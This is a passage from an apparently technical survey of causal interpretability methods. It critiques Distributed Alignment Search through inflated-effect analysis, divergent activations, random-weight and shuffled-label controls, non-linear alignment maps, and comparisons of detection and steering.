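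The vector remaining after this calculation has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to unit length, as the swap formula requires, the output changes to 5 and the correct direction passes. The faulty direction also passes, because it leaves the same unit vector. Without rescaling, the faulty direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. So the test doesn't distinguish the correct direction from the faulty one in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one and different directions leave different remainders. Wu and colleagues also note that the code for the GPT-2 experiments does rescale the vectors, so a shortened vector does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

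They argue more broadly that a good direction can overlap with the disconnected dimensions. The activations that real inputs produce vary along some surface in the space, and that surface need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Such overlap is therefore normal and is not by itself evidence of a fault.

They also dispute that DAS found anything in the MLP. The swap changed only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 solves about 92% of the original prompts, so the search failed by the standard of IIA. In their own replication, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate small changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about half without any change in behaviour. That is true, but GPT-2 starts from average odds of about 33 to 1, and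 a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces these to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one MLP. A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the direction, but it would have been a partial success under CausalGym, which scores log odds.

The reply is most convincing about another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", and again found that replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. However, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce one known answer and would probably fail on other facts. These results show that DAS can force an answer, but they are weak evidence about directions trained and tested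 on separate data.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the MLP result. The three-value network can be described equivalently in rotated coordinates, where (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input and the original third coordinate has no special role. Wu and colleagues conclude that one network can support several correct causal explanations, and that a confirmed case of this kind would reveal "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues accept the rotation for the small network, but argue that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP with other components that do different work. They also consider whether the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel, but find it unlikely that this would happen in every MLP between two communicating components.

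The reply weakens the removal test and the experiment on facts, but it does not affect the comparison with the whole MLP. In that comparison, swapping one direction has a large effect, while swapping all the hidden values together has no effect of the same sign. Researchers can make this comparison at any site, whatever they call the result.

### Why the rest of the activation can push back

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the comparison with a short calculation. Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient of the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer with respect to the activation. A swap along a unit vector d moves the activation by (dᵀΔ)d. To first order, which means treating the later layers as linear over this movement, its effect is

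e(d) = (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ)

The movements along any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to wᵀΔ, the effect of whole-state patching. One direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching only if the effects of the remaining directions add up to a negative number.

In their two-dimensional example, the inputs differ only in the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output depends equally on both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), for an effect of 1.207. Patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by (0.146, −0.354), for an effect of −0.207. The source and base have the same second coordinate, so the first movement gives that coordinate a value found in neither input, and the second movement cancels the change.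 Patching only the halfway direction omits the second movement, which makes the effect larger but doesn't isolate the variable any better.

If w is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the coordinate in which the inputs differ. Whole-state patching then has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5) and changes the output by 0.5. This is the dormant pathway described earlier. Smaller angles between Δ and w produce a weaker version called an inflated effect, which is an effect larger than that of whole-state patching at the same site.

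If θ is the angle between Δ and w and is less than 90 degrees, the largest possible effect of one direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

(1 + 1/cos θ)/2

In the AND network from Section 3, the angle was 25 degrees for the single training pair, so DAS could exceed whole-state patching by at most 5%. The excess can be much larger in large models. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the last activation before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7 degrees. At that angle, swapping one direction can have up to 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole activation. The angle is so wide because most of what differs between two inputs doesn't affect the choice between the two answers.

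### Why a difference of means does not overshoot

With many training pairs, Δ and w vary from pair to pair. Suppose, however, that all the gradients point along one shared direction w, as they nearly do in a two-answer task just before the output. If the gradients also have similar lengths, the average effect of a swap is approximately

(wᵀd)(dᵀm)

where m is the average difference between source and base, with the sign reversed for pairs that go from the second class to the first. Setting d to the direction of m gives wᵀm, which is the average effect of whole-state patching. Setting d to the direction of w gives the same value. Only a mixture of the two can exceed it, and the maximum lies halfway between them.

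A difference of means returns the direction of m, and a logistic probe with a strong penalty comes close to it. Neither uses w, so nothing in either method turns its direction towards w. DAS turns towards w because each training step adds some of w to the direction (Section 3), and cross-entropy keeps falling as the swap's effect grows past the natural one. The trained directions were close to the predicted maximum, with a median cosine between 0.89 and 0.98 depending on the model.

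A difference of means that matches the whole-state effect is still not selective, because m also includes correlated attributes such as the alphabet in Section 2.

The result also depends on whether different pairs share a direction. In the name task with twenty possible names, different pairs need different movements, and swapping along a single direction did not match swapping the whole activation in any model. DAS exceeded the whole-activation swap in every case once the subspace had 16 or more dimensions.

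### Changing only the objective

Changing only the training loss removes most of DAS's excess effect (Section 7). Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting from the same directions with each loss. Just before the output, they used the effect of patching the whole state as the reference, which at that point equals the effect of replacing the input.

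DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the natural effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the natural effect, depending on the model. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared distance from each pair's natural effect reduced the median deviation from the natural effect to 3.0%. CDAS, which matches the source run's output distribution (Section 4), had median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times the natural effect.

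At earlier layers the natural effect of a site is usually smaller, because the output also depends on other positions. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 combinations, whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect, even when another region of the same layer was patched too, but DAS still changed the output. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

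Swaps trained with the squared-error loss still had larger effects than whole-state patching when the target was the effect of replacing the whole input. The median excess was 9% of that effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at each site, the trained effects followed it closely. A loss that aims at a definite value therefore solves the problem only if that value suits the site.

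An untrained direction can also exceed the effect of whole-state patching. With the name tasks excluded and effects summed over all sites, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. A learned direction can make the last token attend more strongly to a word than in either the base run or a run with the whole activation replaced. Holding all later attention weights at their base values removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. The first-order formula does not fully capture such changes. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the formula's predicted maximum.

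### Reporting the whole-state effect alongside DAS

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned swap:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, alone and together with one other region of the layer. Use the version in which the site contributes more.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
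3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned swap does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The whole procedure requires at most five runs with a swap for each test pair, and it needs no further training.

The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B and the film review from Section 7, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Each effect is a fraction of the effect of replacing the whole input.

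| Site | Whole-state patching | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last activation before the output | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, DAS transfers about as much as the network itself does. At "cherished" in layer 10, the whole activation contributes only a tenth of the answer, but a reader who saw only the DAS effects would think the word still determined most of it. Nearly all of the excess in the DAS effect there depends on changed attention. Just before the output, fixing attention makes no difference because the excess comes entirely from the angle between Δ and w.

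IIA cannot show such an excess once whole-state patching already produces the right answer for every pair.

Because the check measures only the size of an effect, a faulty direction can pass it. In the three-value network, the direction through the dormant value has the same effect as the whole activation, so its ratio is 1. A sound direction can also have a ratio above 1. The name-tracking direction in the residual stream had 1.14 times the effect of the whole activation, yet it agreed well with the direction that Makelov and colleagues computed from the later heads.

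The comparison also assumes that the inputs have no other difference at the site that pushes the output the other way. For example, in the AND network with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying only p should change the answer to "true", and swapping along the correct direction raises the output by 1.28. Whole-state patching also copies q = 0, so it raises the output by only 0.68. The correct swap has 1.9 times the effect of whole-state patching because it isolates p. A ratio above 1 is therefore suspicious only when the pairs rule out such opposing differences, as closely matched pairs usually do.

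The check also cannot replace RAVEL's test for leakage, because a swap with a ratio of 1 for continent may leave the language unchanged or change it completely.

### Activations that the network never produces

An unusually large effect is one sign that a swap has put the network into an unusual state, but a swap can do this even when its effect is a normal size. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call the resulting activations divergent. They prove that exchanging coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce one outside the natural set, unless every value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside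 the disc.

City attributes fail this condition, since no city is in both Asia and France. Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models. They altered activations with Boundless DAS, by adding a difference of means, and by passing them through a sparse autoencoder. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

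Some of these differences are harmless. If a direction has no effect on later layers, an unusual value along it cannot affect the output. An unusual value can also be harmless if later layers respond only to its sign and the swap leaves the sign unchanged. But whether a difference is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. A change that leaves the final answer intact may still alter an intermediate layer, which would mislead a researcher studying that layer.

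Harmful differences activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network predicts class A if any unit is active. Of the two natural A inputs, one activates only the first unit and the other activates only the second. The two B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class means to a B input should change the prediction to A, and it does. But for one of the B inputs, the only active unit is the third, which no natural input activates. The experiment therefore appears to confirm the hypothesis about class A while relying on a different mechanism.

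In an extended version of this network, the same altered activation gives A in most contexts but a third class, C, in some, although those contexts never lead to C on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this side effect a dormant behavioural change. A researcher would find it only by testing a context that produces C, and it isn't possible to test every context.

This example adds a vector instead of swapping a coordinate, so it does not contradict the result that swaps along a difference of means match whole-state patching. But it shows that a simple direction, computed without training on outputs, can also activate a hidden route.

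Whole-state patching keeps the activations at the patched site natural, but the other positions still hold their base values, so the combination across positions can be one the network would not normally produce. In Pythia-410m, replacing the activations at both emotional words of the film review at layer 14 had 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compare a learned swap with the effect of whole-state patching at the same site rather than the effect of replacing the whole input, except where those two effects are equal by construction.

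As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they collect natural activations that have the variable values the swapped activation is supposed to have, and average them to get a target h_CL. The added term is

½‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_CL)

which favours activations that are close to the target and point in the same direction. They tested it on the price task that Boundless DAS had solved in Alpaca (Section 4). With a small weight on the new term, the swapped activations moved closer to natural ones and IIA did not fall.

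A second version applies the term only inside the learned subspaces and drops the cross-entropy loss. On artificial activations with two known features and ten classes, it reduced the distance to the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99% for both losses. The subspaces also transferred better to classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

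These results do not show that the remedy removes hidden routes. The term penalises harmless and harmful differences alike, and a small remaining difference could still activate a silent unit. Suitable targets can also be hard to find. The original data for the price task contained few activations with the right values, so the researchers had to generate more inputs. To change Paris's continent to Asia, the first version would need natural activations of a city that is in Asia but otherwise matches Paris, and no such city exists if the causal model also includes the country. The second version avoids this problem because it needs only the continent part of activations from Asian cities. But if those cities also share features of language or country, their average can include those features, and the added term would then pull the subspace's values towards them too.

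## Control experiments for learned subspaces

A high IIA can mean that DAS found a variable the network computes, or that training adjusted a flexible map until the outputs matched. One way to distinguish these is to repeat the search where the variable is absent. If DAS still scores well on an untrained network, or with answers that follow no rule, the original score is weak evidence that the network computes the variable. The whole-state comparison in Section 8 addresses a different question, the size of an effect at one site.

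### Networks that have learned nothing

Geiger and colleagues ran the first such control in the paper that introduced DAS. They took networks with random weights, which solve the equality task from Section 3 only 50% of the time, and trained rotations on them as usual. An IIA well above 50% would have meant that DAS can produce the counterfactual outputs without learned structure. In small networks IIA stayed at chance, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. In a later replication, the highest IIA was 64%, for a layer 256 times as large as the input.

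Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but the rise with width suggests a weaker conclusion. A very wide random layer computes thousands of arbitrary combinations of its inputs. Some of these will correlate with whether w equals x, and DAS can combine them with others that affect the output, as in the dormant pathway of Section 8. A layer 256 times as large as its 16 inputs has 4,096 neurons, the same size as an activation in Llama-2-7B. The comparison is loose, since a sentence carries far more information than 16 numbers, but a control that succeeds on a narrow network does not show that the same control would succeed on a wide one.

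### Random weights and shuffled labels in BERT

The original paper has no such control for its second experiment, in which DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 on BERT. A single author's blog study from 2026, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, added one. The author repeated the search at layer 9 with 256 dimensions per variable and obtained IIAs of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952 from three random seeds. The best of these served as the baseline:

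| What the author randomised | What a high IIA would have meant | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.952 |
| All of BERT's weights | DAS needs no learned structure | 0.393 |
| The counterfactual answers, by shuffling them | DAS can fit any set of answers | 0.507 |
| The causal model's two variables, by assigning random values | DAS can fit any program | 0.503 |

DAS passed all three tests, but some of the scores are less informative than they look. The random network's IIA of 0.393 is oddly low, because giving the same answer every time should be right for about half of the pairs. The study measures task performance by F1, and if it averages F1 over two equally common labels, a constant answer scores 0.333. If the code computed IIA the same way, 0.393 would mean that the swaps hardly changed the random network's output.

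No method could predict shuffled answers on new pairs, so a held-out score near 0.5 would be guaranteed. The training loss is better evidence that the rotation did not simply memorise the shuffled answers, because it ended at 680 for them and 77 for the correct program. CausalGym's control (Section 7) is more demanding because its arbitrary answers follow a consistent rule, and DAS learned to produce them.

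The author also randomised BERT from the top down, one layer at a time:

| Randomised parts | F1 on the task | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 10–11 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Classifier and layers 9–11 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Classifier and layers 8–11 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Classifier and layers 7–11 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
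| Everything | 0.333 | 0.339 |

The author counts this gradual decline as a third success, since DAS evidently depends on what the layers around the swap have learned. The rows for layers 10 and 11 can also be read less favourably. With those layers randomised, the network no longer does the task and apparently gives the same answer to every input, yet IIA is still about 0.7. The layers up to 9 still carry what they learned about the words. Assuming the author retrained the rotation at each step, DAS found a rotation that carries this information through the random upper layers to the expected output. Swaps are supposed to rule out information like this, which can be decoded but which the network does not use.

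The study lists as a limitation that it tested only obviously wrong causal models. Geiger and colleagues had already tested BERT against a plausible rival program, which stores the identity of one of the two words instead of negation and entailment. At layer 9, the rival reached an IIA of 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for the intended program. Shuffled answers scored about 0.45 below the correct program in the replication, but the rival was never more than 0.06 below the intended program at the same subspace size.

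### When the alignment map can be any function

DAS uses a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function in its place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this function the alignment map. They prove that if it may be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

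1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
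5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability one, even though it sounds the strongest. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million samples in a small trained network. Only the fifth assumption concerns what the network has learned, and it covers the network's answers but not how it reaches them.

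The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose the map turns the activation for "Paris is in the continent of" into the code (0.1, 0.1) and the one for "Tokyo is a large city" into (0.2, 0.2). Either coordinate alone identifies the input. Replacing the first coordinate of the Paris code with Tokyo's gives (0.2, 0.1), which no ordinary input has. The inverse map may send this code to any unused activation, so we choose one that makes the network answer "Asia". Doing the same for every pair gives a perfect IIA. All the knowledge about continents is now in the map, and the network only needs to be able to output "Asia".

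### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks of different sizes as alignment maps. On equality networks with random weights, the largest maps reached an IIA of more than 80%, while a rotation of the same 16 neurons found almost no alignment.

They then tested the name-tracking task from Section 8 on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The program stores whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and the swap replaced half of the dimensions at the middle layer. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, scored lower than their untrained versions. This drop makes it hard to interpret IIA as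 a measure of what the network has learned.

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before that step. Maps with one or two layers reached nearly perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end.

These searches also show that a search that seems to have failed can succeed with more training. For the smallest untrained model, the loss levelled off between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. The settings in the BERT replication give DAS about 1,875 training steps. A rotation has much less freedom than a reversible network, so training one might never produce such a solution, but a longer run on random weights would be a stronger control.

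Practical maps have limits. In the trained equality network, the IIA for the program that stores the identity of w stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted those examples with an IIA above 99%, so the full set was apparently too large for a map of that size to memorise.

### Why linearity is a substantive assumption

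The lookup-table proof fails for rotations, because a rotation cannot give each activation an arbitrary code. Much of what makes a high IIA non-trivial is therefore the restriction to linear maps, which assumes that networks store variables along directions. If a network does store a variable this way, the restriction excludes many false alignments and loses little. Otherwise, DAS will miss the variable and may also be wrong about where it is. In Section 3, DAS found the two equality relations easily in the first layer but could no longer find them by the third. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The DAS results show where the relations lie along directions, which may differ from where the network has the information.

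Researchers who drop the restriction face the dilemma in the paper's title, since they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The non-linear extensions of DAS in Section 6 raise the same difficulty. Sutter and colleagues cite some evidence of curved representations, from work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a two-dimensional swap can copy it, but not every curved shape fits inside a small subspace.

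Researchers who study probes faced this problem earlier. If different inputs always have different activations, a large enough probe can compute any property of the input from the activations, even in an untrained network. They responded by subtracting the score on a control task (Section 7), weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the labels can be with the probe's help. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved. Swaps seemed to avoid the problem because they test the network itself. The theorem shows that they don't avoid it when the map is unrestricted, because such a map can compute the variable on its own, as a powerful probe can.

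### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Restricting the map does not guarantee a single answer either. When Méloux and colleagues searched small networks (Section 1), they only assigned groups of neurons to a program's variables, without using rotations or non-linear maps. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exactly one of a and b". One program for this first computes "a or b" and "a and b", and another first computes "a but not b" and "b but not a". Across just two candidate programs, they found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, and each program had some.

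In a larger set of networks, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond four did not reduce it further. These tasks have only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so few swaps could distinguish two programs. Language offers many more, so the counts are weak evidence about large models. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

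One reply is that uniqueness does not matter, a position Méloux and colleagues find in Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS (Section 8). That defence argues in part that a learned subspace is useful if it lets researchers predict and control the output. This is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not help determine whether a model stores a city's continent or works it out from the country (Section 3).

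### Dead salmons and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, but it had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it shows that a probe on the activations of a BERT model with random weights can predict sentiment better than chance.

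The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with a null model, a version of the system that lacks the supposed mechanism. For a swap, the estimate is IIA, which researchers usually report as a single number although it depends on a sample of pairs and often on a random start. Suitable null models include the same architecture with random weights, a network with one re-initialised block, shuffled labels, a random rotation of the activations and a partly trained checkpoint. A random rotation can show whether the chosen subspace matters, while a partly trained checkpoint can show whether the alignment appeared before the ability it is meant to explain. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the 410-million-parameter model, the eight-layer map fails the checkpoint test and the linear map does much better.

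A null model needs only 20 random versions to allow a p-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with B versions is 1/(B + 1). The table of controls for BERT has one fully random network per subspace size, which cannot give a p-value below 0.5. However, the gap between 0.95 and 0.39 is so wide that more random networks would probably not close it.

A comparison with random networks cannot distinguish between two explanations that both depend on learned structure. The paper attributes this problem in causal methods to overdetermination, where several mechanisms in a network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It recommends using a richer set of interventions and, if several explanations still remain, reporting all of them.

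### Held-out names and rival programs

Defenders of DAS can answer the theorem by requiring success on new inputs, since a lookup table has no entries for them. The results depend heavily on how new the inputs are. In the language-model experiments above, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models therefore seem to have depended on familiar names. RAVEL's test on unseen entities is the corresponding safeguard for cities.

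Another answer is to keep the map linear. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy during training, as it should if DAS detects what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. They add that the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may also learn part of the task.

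The most direct answer is to test competing causal models in a network whose program is known. Sutter and colleagues built such networks for a task with three equalities, p, q and r. One program computes "p and q" and "q and r", then joins the results with "or". The other computes "p or r" and combines it with q. Both always give the same answer. Using interchange intervention training (Section 3), the researchers built one program or the other into the second layer, froze the network and searched for both:

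| Program built into the network | IIA for that program, linear map | IIA for the rival, linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | Almost no difference between the programs |
| q, "p or r" | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | Perfect for both |

Linear maps identified the right program in both networks, but non-linear maps could not distinguish the two programs. Half of the swaps in this task should change the answer, so swaps that have no effect score 0.50. The rival program scored 0.75, halfway between that baseline and a perfect score, even though the network was trained to use the other program. An IIA of around 0.7 for a single causal model, which DAS reached for two of the price programs in Alpaca (Section 4), is therefore poor evidence on its own that the network follows that model.

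## How each method holds up when the data change

Most comparisons so far train and test on similar inputs, although RAVEL holds out some cities and prompts. A larger change in the data can break a correlation a probe relies on. Features the network uses to compute its answer may hold up better, because when they are wrong, the answer should be wrong too.

### Predicting whether a model's answer is correct

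In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a prompt correctly. The five tasks were tracking names (Section 8), judging price ranges (Section 4), naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter.

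Half of the answers in each test set are correct. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The two kinds of baseline are confidence and correctness probes. Confidence is the average log probability that the model assigns to its own output tokens. A correctness probe is a linear classifier fitted to activations labelled "correct" or "wrong", usually taken from the last token of the prompt.

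The two causal methods start from a causal model that earlier work had proposed for the task. The researchers used DAS to find a subspace for its key variable, training on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. For a city's country, counterfactual simulation then works as follows:

1. Run the test prompt, for example about Paris, and record the model's answer and the activation's coordinates in the country subspace.
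2. Take a prompt about another city that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Run this second prompt with Paris's coordinates swapped into the subspace.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer it gave for Paris.
5. Repeat with other cities. The share of matches is the score.

If the score is low, the original answer probably did not come from the usual subspace. But an answer can be wrong even when the score is high. If the model stores the wrong country for a city and outputs it, the swap will reproduce the mistake.

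Value probing avoids these extra runs. It uses only prompts the model answered correctly to fit a linear classifier inside the subspace, which predicts the variable's value, here the country. The score for a test prompt is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely country, so an activation near the boundary between two countries gets a low score.

The scores on prompts like those used for training were:

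| Method | Prices | Names | Cities | MMLU | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first tokens | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Correctness probe, last token | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correctness probe, causal variable | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

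The researchers then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task itself the same but lowered the model's accuracy, by between 1 and 27 points. Seven of these changes show the pattern:

| Change | Confidence, first tokens | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
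| Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City prompt in Japanese | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Different worked examples for cities | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU with a distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

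Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes. One exception was longer Harry Potter passages, where confidence in the answer tokens alone reached 0.93.

The two correctness probes best compare the features themselves, because they use the same labels and the same kind of classifier. For prices, names and cities, the causal variable lies at a token before the end of the prompt. On these tasks, the probe at the causal variable led the other by an average of 3 points on the original prompts (0.92 to 0.89) and 11 points on the changed prompts (0.81 to 0.70). For MMLU and Harry Potter, the causal variable lies at the last token, and the two probes score almost the same. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading the right token, which whole-state patching can also find without training a subspace.

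Counterfactual simulation has the further advantage of running the model's own later layers on the swapped activation. Knowing the causal subspace was not enough to make a good predictor. Value probing uses the subspace without running those layers, and it averaged only 0.75 over the ten changes, compared with 0.72 for confidence.

Subspaces with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early-layer subspaces had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it answers correctly.

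Correlational features can also hold up when the data change. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to check whether parentheses balance, and found that attention patterns could predict behaviour on new kinds of input without any intervention. An abstract from the Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML reports that probes trained on synthetic text to detect potentially harmful conversations reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real data.

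### Reading and steering correlated concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. They then varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data from 0 to 1. The two were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

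For Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured how closely a probe's output, or the single best SAE feature, followed each concept on the test sentences. Probes did substantially better than SAEs, and their scores stayed fairly stable until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, then fell. In principle, a few examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them, but most methods got worse well before the correlation reached 1.

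A direction can be unsuitable for swapping even when its reading score is stable. In the city example from Section 2, the LDA direction tilts 18 degrees towards the alphabet. On data where continent and alphabet are uncorrelated, this tilt lowers the correlation between the reading and the continent by only 5%. But a swap from Jakarta, which should have no effect, moves Tokyo about 30% of the way to Europe. The correlation falls with the cosine of the tilt, which changes slowly at small angles, while leakage rises almost in proportion to the angle.

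Mueller and colleagues also tested steering, or changing an activation to push the output towards a concept. They set one SAE feature to five times its maximum value and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. To score selectivity, they divided the change in the target by the total change in all unrelated concept values. The average score was about 0.3 for most SAEs, so the unrelated changes added up to roughly three times the change in the target. There were seven to nine unrelated values, so each changed on average by about 40% as much as the target.

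Training the SAEs on more strongly correlated data made little difference to this interference. Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interact, but each could still change several concepts. This did not show up in the reading tests, where most features followed only one concept.

These steering results cover only SAE features, so they do not show how probe or DAS directions would have performed. The final-layer probes were accurate on ordinary sentences, but they may not remain accurate on activations pushed far outside the normal range.

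### The gap between detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering for 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each method had 144 training examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as passages that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model followed an unrelated instruction. A language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on each of presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades.

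| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
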